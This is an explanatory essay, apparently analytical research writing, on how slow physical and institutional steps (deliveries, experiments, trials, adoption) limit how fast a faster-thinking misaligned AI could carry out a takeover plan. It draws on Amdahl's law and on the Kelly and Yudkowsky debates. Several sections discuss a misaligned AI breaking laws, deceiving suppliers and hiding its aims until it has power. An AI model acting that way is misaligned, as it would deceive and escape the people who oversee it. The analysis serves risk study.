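# How Slow Physical and Institutional Steps Limit the Advantage of Faster-Thinking AI

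## Why do slow steps limit how much a faster thinker gains?

AI systems read and write faster than people do, and some people worry that an advanced AI could take power before anyone could respond. The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it works for. But a plan to gain lasting power over the physical world would probably depend on factories, ports, banks, laboratories and offices, which don't speed up just because an AI thinks faster. If AIs of roughly human ability ran far faster than people, how much sooner could they finish such a plan?

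Past a certain thinking speed, how much AIs can speed up a plan depends almost entirely on the share of its time that originally went to thinking.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind this limit comes from computing. Amdahl (1967) wanted to dampen enthusiasm for computers with many processors working in parallel. About 40 percent of the instructions that programs executed at the time were for housekeeping, which meant fetching and arranging data, and this work seemed to run only in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. The whole job could then run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the rest. The maximum speedup is one divided by the share of the work that stays sequential, so it is 5 when that share is a fifth and 7 when it is a seventh.

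The 1967 paper has no equation, but later writers condensed its argument into one, now known as Amdahl's law. It applies to any job in which some of the work can go faster and the rest cannot:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the accelerable share, the fraction of the plan's elapsed time that faster thinking could shorten, and s is the speed-up factor, how many times faster that part now runs. The remainder, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The denominator is therefore the plan's new duration as a fraction of the old one, and dividing 1 by it gives how many times faster the whole plan finishes.

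Suppose a plan would take people 100 days, half spent thinking and half waiting for deliveries. Each delivery is a serial step, meaning it must finish before the next step can begin, so extra workers or extra copies of an AI cannot remove the wait. AIs that think 10 times faster than people need 5 days for the thinking and still wait 50, so the plan takes 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. At 100 times human speed, the thinking takes half a day and the plan takes 50.5 days, a speed-up of 2.0. Going from 10 to 100 times human speed therefore saves 4.5 days, slightly less than the 5 days saved by cutting delivery time by a tenth.

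A plan gains more when thinking takes up a larger share of its time. If thinking filled 90 of the 100 days, the same two speeds would give speed-ups of 5.3 and 9.2. But as s grows, p/s approaches zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) without ever reaching it.

| Accelerable share (p) | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | Ceiling, 1/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
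| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

METR, a group that tests what AI agents can do, launches about 1,000 runs to assess a new model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In theory the runs need only about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and several people have to review the suspicious runs. Even if the runs took no time, a one-week evaluation would still last six days.

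Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies the same formula to whole fields of science and engineering. In pure mathematics, perhaps 90 percent of the bottleneck is insight and routine labour, which allows a tenfold acceleration. Commercial aviation requires building prototypes, running thousands of hours of physical tests, convincing regulators and replacing fleets. If AI can address 30 percent of that work, even a perfect AI would speed the field up only about 1.4 times. These percentages are guesses, and Duraisamy grants that they could shift once AI crosses some threshold of ability. Estimates for a takeover-relevant plan, a sequence of steps by which AIs could gain power that people cannot take back, have the same weakness. One can measure how fast a model runs, but nobody has watched such a plan unfold, so its p has to be estimated by breaking the plan into steps and asking how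 long each one takes.

### The critical path

Amdahl's law treats a plan as a single sequence of steps. In most real plans, some steps run in parallel, so adding up the hours of thinking gives the wrong value for p. Project planners instead look for the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, because its length determines how long the project takes. Morgan Walker of DuPont and James Kelley of Remington Rand developed this method in the late 1950s.

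For example, a plan might have three steps. One person orders a machine, which takes 30 days to arrive. Meanwhile, another person spends 20 days writing its control software. Once both are ready, installing and testing the machine takes another 10 days. The critical path runs through delivery and installation and lasts 40 days. The software has 10 days of slack, meaning it could be up to 10 days late without delaying anything.

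If an AI writes the software ten times faster, in 2 days, the plan still takes 40 days. Only the slack changes, from 10 days to 28. The correct value of p is zero, because no software writing lies on the critical path. Calculating p from total effort would give the wrong answer. The software is 20 of the 60 days of work, so p would be 1/3 and the ceiling would be 1.5.

Speeding up a step that is on the path can also save less time than expected. Suppose the software takes people 45 days, which puts it on the path and makes the whole plan last 55 days. The AI now saves about 40 days of writing, but the plan gets only 15 days shorter because the delivery becomes the longest wait. Applying Amdahl's formula to the original path alone would give a speed-up of 3.8, while the actual speed-up is under 1.4.

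The 30-day delivery is a lead time, the time from placing an order to receiving the goods. A lead time can include both process time, when a person or a machine is working on the item, and queue time, when the order is waiting its turn. Suppose that 24 of the 30 days are queue time, so that the delivery would take 6 days without the queue. Faster thinking does not make a lathe cut metal more quickly, but a planner might find a machine already in stock, pay for an earlier slot, or place the order before being sure of needing it.

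In the original example, where the software takes 20 days to write, removing the queue shortens the plan from 40 days to 30. The software is then on the critical path, so writing it faster shortens the plan further. If the AI also writes the software in 2 days, the plan takes 16 days. Fast writing alone saves nothing and skipping the queue alone saves 10 days, but together they save 24. An estimate will therefore understate what a fast planner can gain if it treats every quoted lead time as fixed, and overstate it if it treats all waiting as bad organisation. Estimating the gain requires evidence, for each kind of step, of how much of the lead time is queue and how much is process.

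### Doing more instead of finishing sooner

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) challenged Amdahl's formula with results from Sandia National Laboratories, where three practical simulations reached speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a 1,024-processor computer. The sequential part of those programs was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which the formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200.

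The explanation was that outside academic research hardly anyone runs the same fixed problem on a bigger computer. People with more processors choose a finer grid or more time steps. The parallel work grows, while program loading and other sequential chores stay about the same size. Gustafson proposed treating the running time as constant and asking how much more work fits into it:

scaled speed-up = (1 − p) + p × s

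with p now measured as a share of the fast system's own time. A note added to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, by Justin Rattner of Intel, concedes the point for problems that grow in this way.

Suppose a plan fills 100 days, half of them spent waiting. AIs running at 100 times human speed would still take 100 days, but they would get through 50.5 times as much as people would in that time. They would wait the same 50 days and use the other 50 for thinking that would take people 5,000 days, so people would need 5,050 days to do the same.

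Whether the extra thinking matters depends on what is likely to defeat the plan. If the danger to the AI is that people notice and respond, calendar time matters, and people still have 100 days however much the AI thinks. If plans of this kind mostly fail because of poor preparation, 5,000 days of thought could help a great deal, because the AI could prepare for many more setbacks, or compare thousands of plans and choose one with fewer waits. Gustafson's result also depends on the fact that the sequential part of the Sandia programs did not grow with the problem. A more ambitious plan in the physical world may well need more experiments and deliveries, which would increase the waiting as well as the thinking.

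### How fast AI systems work now

Arguments for a huge value of s often start by comparing hardware. Brain synapses typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. The clock in a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second. By that ratio, AI seems to think at least ten million times faster than people.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when Nvidia's H100 was its latest AI chip, shows why a chip's clock speed doesn't measure how fast an AI thinks. A single clock tick accomplishes nothing useful. On the older A100 chip, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and the quickest possible matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical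 model has to do some 200 of these one after another to produce a token (a word or part of one), so each token takes about 20 milliseconds. Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, a single line of thought runs at about 50 tokens a second, which is not much faster than people read.

The figure of 50 has since fallen, but the reasoning behind it holds up well. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. GPUs lose time moving a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, between memory on the chip and memory off it. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) explains that Cerebras fits 44 gigabytes of memory on each wafer-sized chip and keeps the weights there. Even at 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, which is more than a million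 ticks of a one-gigahertz clock.

Ordinary service is much slower. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, lists that model at 62 tokens a second in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 writes 53 tokens a second and has a fast mode that runs at about two and a half times standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Tokens per second are still not the same thing as time to finish a job. When Cerebras compared the Ultrafast service with standard GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of knowledge-work tasks, Er reports, the tasks finished 5.6 times sooner. This is Amdahl's law at work inside a computer. If the model really did write 14 times faster throughout, the formula puts p at about 0.88. The other 12 percent of the original time presumably went on things like running programs and opening files, and an infinitely fast model would have sped the tasks up less than ninefold.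 (If the model gained less than 14 in those runs, the untouched remainder was smaller.)

As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists minutes per task across nine demanding tests of longer agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps on a computer. The top scorer, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting, scored 65 and took 41.5 minutes. Another model scored 62 and took 14.1 minutes. Its *Comparison of Models* lists GPT-6 Luna, on its low setting, among the fastest at 0.6 minutes. These times are the number of tokens a model writes divided by its writing speed, so they exclude time spent waiting for other programs to finish.

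How this compares with people is harder to measure. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than skilled professionals on the software tasks they complete, but gives no exact number because the speed varies so much with the provider and the set-up. Its better-known figure, the time horizon, measures how hard the tasks are, not how fast the agent works. A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the agent may finish them much sooner.

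Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a higher estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he writes that powerful AI will absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on models in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models had tended to reduce this speed and better chips to increase it, and so far the two effects had roughly cancelled out. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the range and warns that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold such an AI back.

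METR's "several times" compares whole jobs, including the time the agent spends waiting for code to run, so it belongs on the left side of Amdahl's equation. Amodei's "10 to 100 times" is nearer to s, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. Raw output speed can suggest a higher value for s. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one participant equates 50 tokens with about 20 words and assumes a quick typist manages one word a second. At that rate, 750 tokens a second is about 300 times typing speed. But people do not think at the speed they type, and models spend a large share of their tokens on reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort takes more than three minutes to reach the first token of its answer. A fair working value for s seems to be between 10 and 100, with the fastest services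 pushing it upwards.

That figure could turn out to be far too low. Another participant in the *Processor clock speeds* discussion calculated that purpose-built chips could run a model about a million times faster than the brain, using some 2,400 times as much hardware as a leading model of the time. Someone who replied doubted that signals could cross that much silicon fast enough. For a plan with p = 0.9, their disagreement only affects whether the overall speed-up is 9.2 or 10.

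### Speed, numbers and quality of thought

The powerful AI Amodei describes is fast, runs as millions of copies, and is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. These traits affect how long a plan takes in different ways, though people often lump them together as AI being "faster".

Running more copies of an AI speeds up work that can be divided among them. METR will not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand solvers could finish them in an hour. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide because each repair exposes the next fault, so most of the thousand solvers would have nothing to do most of the time. Similarly, a GPU can serve many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but each request still has to wait for its own next token. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recommends comparing the total arithmetic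 done by AIs and by brains. For the same reason, that comparison measures how much thinking gets done but is a poor guide to how soon any one chain of thought will end. Copies also have to coordinate. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but do only 1.8 times the work, because they would keep conflicting over the same data.

METR attributes much of its agents' lead over people to taking fewer actions. The agents often write a piece of code in one go where a person would write and rewrite it, and they need to look up fewer things. Some of their apparent speed is therefore skill, which can also reduce the waiting in a plan, as faster thinking alone can't. An engineer who gets a design right the first time waits for one delivery of parts, while a less able one might wait for three in a row, however quickly either of them thinks between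 deliveries.

A more capable AI would also be able to replace some experiments with better thinking. Assuming roughly human ability leaves out this advantage, which is reasonable for isolating the effect of speed. People disagree about how many experiments better thinking could replace. Amodei expects greater intelligence to make it possible to get around many obstacles over time, but he still thinks a project such as developing a cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that no further intelligence can reduce, because cells and animals run at a fixed speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

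## Does faster thinking replace waiting on the physical world?

People debated whether a fast mind could do without slow experiments long before today's language models existed. In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked a story popular among people who expected AI to transform the world almost immediately. In the story, an AI smarter than people works out within hours how proteins fold, then emails rush orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later the parcels arrive, and their contents assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and argued that "not much" would happen the next day.

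### Thoughts without experiments

Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He argues that nobody could find out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the data needed to pick the right hypothesis do not exist yet. Getting them takes experiments on living things, which last days, months or years. Much smarter physicists would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run much faster than a real one, but someone still has to check it against real cells, which grow at their usual speed.

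A reader of Kelly's newsletter objected that biologists and economists already experiment on detailed computer models, and that experimenting on a model is a kind of thinking. This seems right where the model is well tested. Engineers have to check a model of airflow against real wings, but once they trust it, they can try thousands of designs on a computer. An AI could use every model that people have already checked. It would still have to wait for real-world results where no trusted model exists, which is likely if its plan relies on a new technology.

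Kelly shows that some waiting will remain, but not how much. He expects a smarter-than-human AI to speed up science, and his claim that results won't be instant would hold whether the delay was a week or a century. That difference could greatly affect whether people have time to notice a takeover attempt and stop it.

### Where instruments set the pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI, worked through several rounds of replies to the same objection. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts by arguing that time is useful because it lets events happen one after another, a property he calls serial causal depth. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, and he infers from this that the company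 expected its largest gains to come from discoveries that build on earlier ones.

Computers are very good at running long chains of dependent steps. A neuron fires about 100 times a second, so a brain can fit only about 100 dependent steps into a second, however many neurons work in parallel. A conversation that ran nonstop for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor could carry out a hundred times that many operations in sequence in a day. Yudkowsky concedes that these operations are very simple. Even so, a language model writing 750 tokens a second produces about 65 million in a day, one after another.

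That helps only with steps that happen inside the computer. Yudkowsky considers the objection that fast thinking may be useless without fast sensors and fast ways of moving things. Particle physicists have to wait for accelerators, and astronomers for telescopes. He suggests that if every astronomer thought twice as fast, they would mostly just be more frustrated about telescope time. Theoretical mathematics, by contrast, is limited almost entirely by how fast mathematicians think.

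Yudkowsky replies that today's instruments are weak evidence of how fast instruments could be. Nobody can buy a faster brain for a researcher, so there has been little reason to build equipment that works faster than researchers can use it. If thinking became fast and equipment became the bottleneck, he argues, a sensible investor would pay for faster equipment. As evidence that people are usually the slow part, he points out that most laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep, while observatories and particle accelerators, where the equipment is the limit, schedule every minute.

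This evidence is weaker than it looks. Experiments may continue in a laboratory with its lights off. Bacteria keep growing in the incubator overnight, and the staff may have gone home because they had nothing to do until morning. Where work does stop, it is partly because no one is there to load samples and clean equipment, and faster thinking doesn't help with that. The observation also covers only a small range of speeds. A laboratory that works eight hours a day could at most triple its hours by never closing, which is little help in predicting what would limit it if its researchers thought 100 times faster.

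Yudkowsky raises a different problem with his own reply. New instruments take much longer to build than an algorithm takes to rewrite, so progress might still be slow even if all the money went to the slowest part. He compares these instruments to the delayed neutrons in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Splitting uranium atoms released nearly all of these at once, but about 0.6 percent came later, as the fragments broke down. The reaction could not grow without the late neutrons, so it doubled only every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied at the same rate. Similarly, an AI could rely on thought for almost every step of its growth and still grow only as fast as the few steps that need new equipment allow.

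The next reply is that an AI might find ways around the slow equipment by thinking. Yudkowsky argues that if computation alone could predict protein structures, molecular machines would probably follow soon afterwards. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century might need a long time to make advanced tools, but the modern world already has laboratories that make proteins to order and a lot of data that nobody has fully exploited.

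Part of this has since come true. AlphaFold, which Amodei counts among the revolutionary breakthroughs in biology, predicts protein structures by computer. Its success supports Yudkowsky against Kelly, because computation largely solved a problem that had taken laboratories months or years per protein. But AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory work on protein structures, as Kelly would have expected, and nobody has yet built the molecular machines. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that no superintelligence has tried to design them. Still, going from predicting proteins to building with them has evidently taken longer than "soon afterwards" suggests, at least for people and the AI they have had so far.

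### A civilisation with slow internet

Yudkowsky thinks the objection gets much of its force from a misleading picture of a fast AI as a spirit trapped inside a statue, able to think but hardly able to move. He prefers to imagine a whole civilisation living at high speed in a box with a slow internet connection. At 100 times human speed, a 100-megabit connection would feel like a 1-megabit one, and next-day delivery would feel like a wait of more than three months. The inhabitants would learn all they could from the data they had, start many things at once, and use each slow tool to get a faster one.

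He concludes that such an AI might well spend time waiting for the world, but that the wait might not look long from outside. He gives no estimate to support this. In a joking footnote, an AI complains that it took over the world in four days but had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. Those figures imply a mind running about 1.8 million times faster than ours. At 100 times human speed, the same four days would feel like 13 months. Either way, the imagined takeover takes only four days for everyone else because the proteins arrive quickly.

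How short the wait has to be depends on how fast people react. Yudkowsky allows governments weeks or months to react, and less powerful individuals minutes or seconds. Preparation can narrow that gap. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. The company can react as fast as any one employee because it decided months or years earlier what staff should do. A government with a plan ready might likewise respond to an AI much sooner than one that had to write a plan first.

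### Faster rooms and smaller tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen considered how useful speed would be by imagining access to a room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, where a year passes inside for every day outside. Gwern found surprisingly few uses for it, partly because of Amdahl's law. If half of a 100-day plan is spent waiting for deliveries, doing all the thinking in the room would still leave a plan that takes just over 50 days. A scientist could spend a 40-year career developing theories in the room, but laboratories outside would produce only 40 days of new results in that time.

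Gwern argues that most of the room's drawbacks would not apply to an AI. People in the room age at the faster rate, whereas an AI doesn't use up a lifetime by thinking longer. A room holds only so many people, but an AI can run as many copies as it has hardware for. It can also stay in contact with the outside world, so it can place an order, work on other things, and change course when the first result arrives. If the wait is long, it can pause, and then it need lose only calendar time.

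These advantages make speed much easier to use, but they do not make a parcel arrive sooner. The room is better in one respect, because a cell culture taken inside would also grow 365 times faster by outside clocks, which no AI can achieve by thinking.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed as it watches a friend drop a teacup. To that mind, the cup takes hours to reach the carpet, which leaves time to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. At that speed, waiting a day for the new cup to arrive would feel like 27 years. At 10 to 100 times human speed, a more plausible range for AI of the kind that exists now, a half-second fall would seem to last 5 to 50 seconds.

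A fast-thinking mind could cope with the slowness of the physical world by working digitally or with very small tools, according to *Superintelligence 5*. Software responds at computer speed, so such a mind would prefer digital work wherever it could get results that way. Small mechanisms can generally move back and forth faster than large ones. A metre-long robot arm may need a second to swing, while a microscopic one could swing many thousands of times in that second.

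The digital route is more immediately useful than microscopic tools because the software it needs already exists. An AI that can reach its goal through software alone doesn't have to wait for physical deliveries. Microscopic tools that can build useful things might make later steps much faster, but laboratories and factories would first have to develop and produce them at the normal pace.

### What limits intelligence

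Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence, and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". He finds it equally implausible that a large population of brilliant AIs would transform the world in days and that they would add very little. How much they add depends on five other factors that can run short.

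| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals | Find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Too few results from particle accelerators | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies in orbit around one another | Predict only slightly further ahead |
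| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | The speed of light | None |

Only some of these limits are waits in the sense of Amdahl's law. Slow experiments and approvals add days to a plan. Chaos and physical law mostly make certain plans impossible or unreliable, however long anyone waits. A lack of data can cause a delay if someone can collect the data, or rule out a plan or make it unreliable if no one can.

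Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first, but he thinks intelligence will get around many of them over time. His evidence comes from biology, where he used to work. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general. The same few people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments.

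If Amodei is right, much of the delay in biology came from waiting for ideas, and Kelly underrates what thinking can do. The CRISPR case is suggestive, but an idea is easier to recognize as available once someone has had it, and some experiments during those 25 years may have helped people see it. Amodei also notes that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Doing so would raise the number of discoveries per decade without making any particular one arrive ten times sooner. A plan that needs one specific result therefore gains less than medicine as a whole, unless the planner can use whichever discovery comes first.

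Getting around a limit also takes time. Developing a method to replace animal experiments would require experiments, and a bigger particle accelerator would have to be built. Over the decade that Amodei has in mind, this work could easily save more time than it takes. An AI with only a few months to finish a project might have to work within most of the existing limits.

### Speed limits on adoption

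Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limits: invention, which produces new AI methods; innovation, which turns methods into products; and diffusion, which spreads those products through society.

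Invention can stall because researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Innovation is slow where mistakes are costly. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not safely deploy them in large numbers until they had driven well in smaller trials. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change. Factories saw little benefit from electricity until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

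Narayanan and Kapoor also think superhuman speed matters less than people assume, because few real tasks call for very fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. That may be true of single tasks, but it doesn't settle how much time a fast thinker could save over hundreds of ordinary tasks that must be done in sequence.

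*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, argues mainly that the boldest adopters set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but the group cites a survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. In *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid AI progress, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and the military, and little stops AI companies from using their own models immediately. The group concedes that factories and robots face more barriers.

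It also disputes the example of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so the two decades reflect how much data current AI needs. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less practice. This argument is good on learning but weaker on trust, because regulators might still want millions of miles of evidence from a car that learned in 20 hours, even though they don't ask teenagers for that.

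Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They point out that surveys of doctors often count harmless uses such as transcribing notes. In one by the American Medical Association, only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. More fundamentally, they argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Slow early adoption is similarly weak evidence that a misaligned AI would be slow, because one determined actor may move faster than the average across an economy.

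### An AI that ignores the rules

Most of this dispute concerns companies that want customers and obey the law. A misaligned AI trying to take power might not want customers or obey the law, in which case some of the causes of slow adoption would disappear. It would not need millions of office workers to change their habits or a hospital committee to approve a purchase, and it could skip a clinical trial if it did not care who got hurt. Amodei makes the same exception in his list, where the constraints from humans assume an AI unwilling to break laws or harm people.

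An AI that broke the law would still face other delays. Its suppliers, banks and shipping companies would still follow their own rules, and a supplier that requires certain documents would not ship without them. The AI could try to deceive these companies, but each deception would add a chance that someone notices. It could skip the tests that exist to protect other people, but it would still need to test whether something works. Factory owners needed years of trial and error to learn how to use electric motors well, and breaking the law would not have taught them this.

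Narayanan and Kapoor expect rule-breaking to end badly for the AI. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it, and no one would trust such a system with anything important. The AI Futures Project gives a less reassuring example. After an update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on using it. An attempt to seize power would presumably alarm people more than offensive posts did. But the response to Grok took hours even though its misbehaviour was public, and an AI that was trying to avoid attention would probably have longer.

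Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although it may matter more to a takeover than any commercial product. In the follow-up guide, they explain that their economic case depends on slow diffusion, while their safety case depends mainly on people being able to control AI even if it is misaligned. A reader can accept either case without the other, so evidence that businesses adopt AI slowly does not show that a takeover would be slow.

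A further difficulty is that an AI might hide its aims until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that testing can address. If testing failed, companies would install the AI and give it access for their own reasons, at the ordinary commercial pace. The years this took would delay the start of a takeover attempt but not lengthen the attempt itself. For example, if a port took ten years to trust an AI with its cranes, an AI that turned against its owners in the eleventh year would already have access to the cranes.

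## How long do experiments and biological processes take?

Human cells growing in a dish typically divide about once a day, so growing a million from a single cell takes 20 rounds of division, or roughly three weeks. The division time is a time constant, the characteristic pace of a physical, chemical or biological process. A faster-thinking AI would have to wait just as long unless it found a way to use fewer cells or a faster-growing kind.

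### Typical waits

Amodei estimates that experiments on cells and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, animal experiments months or more, and human experiments often years. Some common examples are more specific:

| Process | Typical duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| One division of baker's yeast | 90 minutes | The cell copies its contents |
| Rat study of a drug's general toxicity | 90 days | Harm can build up slowly |
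| Rat study of whether a drug causes cancer | 2 years | Tumours may appear only late in life |
| Large final-stage (phase 3) clinical trial | 1 to 4 years | Patients join, receive treatment and get better or don't |
| Standard strength test of concrete | 28 days | Cement reacts slowly with water |
| Damp-heat test of a solar panel | 1,000 hours, or six weeks | Moisture seeps in |
| Long-term stretching test of power-station steel | 10,000 hours or more, over a year | Hot metal under load deforms slowly |

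People can shorten some of these waits. Many chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature, and makers of sterile medical packaging use this rule to test shelf life. At 55°C instead of 25°C, the plastic should age about eight times faster, so 46 days in a warm chamber simulate a year on the shelf. But too much heat softens the plastic or sets off reactions that would never happen in a storeroom. Manufacturers therefore also keep some packages at normal temperature for the full period to check the result.

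Waits add up when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a team improving a medicine needs ten rounds of cell tests. Each round takes two weeks in the lab and another week to analyse the results and plan the next round, so the project takes 30 weeks. AIs that think 100 times faster cut the ten weeks of analysis and planning to less than a day, but the 20 weeks of tests remain, so the project goes only 1.5 times as fast. If the AIs also choose their tests so well that five rounds are enough, the project takes about ten weeks, and the better choices save as much time as the faster thinking did.

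### The Covid-19 vaccines

Design took up very little of the time in one of the fastest vaccine programmes in history. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for their vaccine, which uses a molecule called mRNA to carry instructions to the body's cells. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

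| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and testing the first batch | 13 January–24 February | 42 |
| Getting permission and preparing the first trial | 24 February–16 March | 21 |
| Early trials, until phase 3 began | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3 trial, until Moderna applied for authorisation | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| Official review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |
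| Total | | 342 |

If only design counts as thinking, faster thinking could shorten just 2 of the 342 days, or about 0.006 of the total, and could speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1.006. Instant design would have brought authorisation forward to 16 December.

This is too strict, because people also think when they prepare trials and review applications. If AIs could have finished all 41 days of design, preparation and review instantly, p would be 0.12, the ceiling would be 1.14, and authorisation would have come on 7 November. The early trials must have involved some planning too. If planning took half of their 133 days, p rises to 0.31 and the ceiling to about 1.5.

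Much of the remaining time depended on biology. Volunteers in the phase 3 trial received two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted cases of illness only from 14 days after the second dose, so no case could count toward the main result until 42 days after the volunteer's first injection. The researchers then had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. Recruiting 30,000 people shortened the wait for cases, since twice as many volunteers produce cases about twice as fast, but recruiting more people could not shorten the 42 days.

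A plan that needed no human trials would avoid most of this delay. But even before the trials, designing the vaccine took only 2 of the first 44 days. Moderna finished making the first batch on 7 February and tested it until 24 February. A standard sterility test takes 14 days because any microbes in the sample need time to grow.

Mass production also took months. Moderna shipped its 100 millionth dose to the US government at the end of March 2021, although it had started large-scale manufacturing well before the trial results came in. The US government had paid for much of this early production, accepting that the doses might be useless.

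The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Most of the improvement came from overlapping steps that companies usually take one after another, along with generous funding and years of earlier research on mRNA. An AI could also save time by planning for steps to overlap, so the tiny share of time spent on design understates how much time a good planner could save. Amodei thinks clinical trials involve a lot of unnecessary bureaucracy, so he would presumably expect some of the remaining 342 days to be cut too.

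### Quick discoveries that still need a laboratory

Several of AI's impressive contributions to biology in 2026 soon raised questions that only experiments could answer. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 agents running Anthropic's Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and contains repeating DNA sequences like those of CRISPR. The agents had found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

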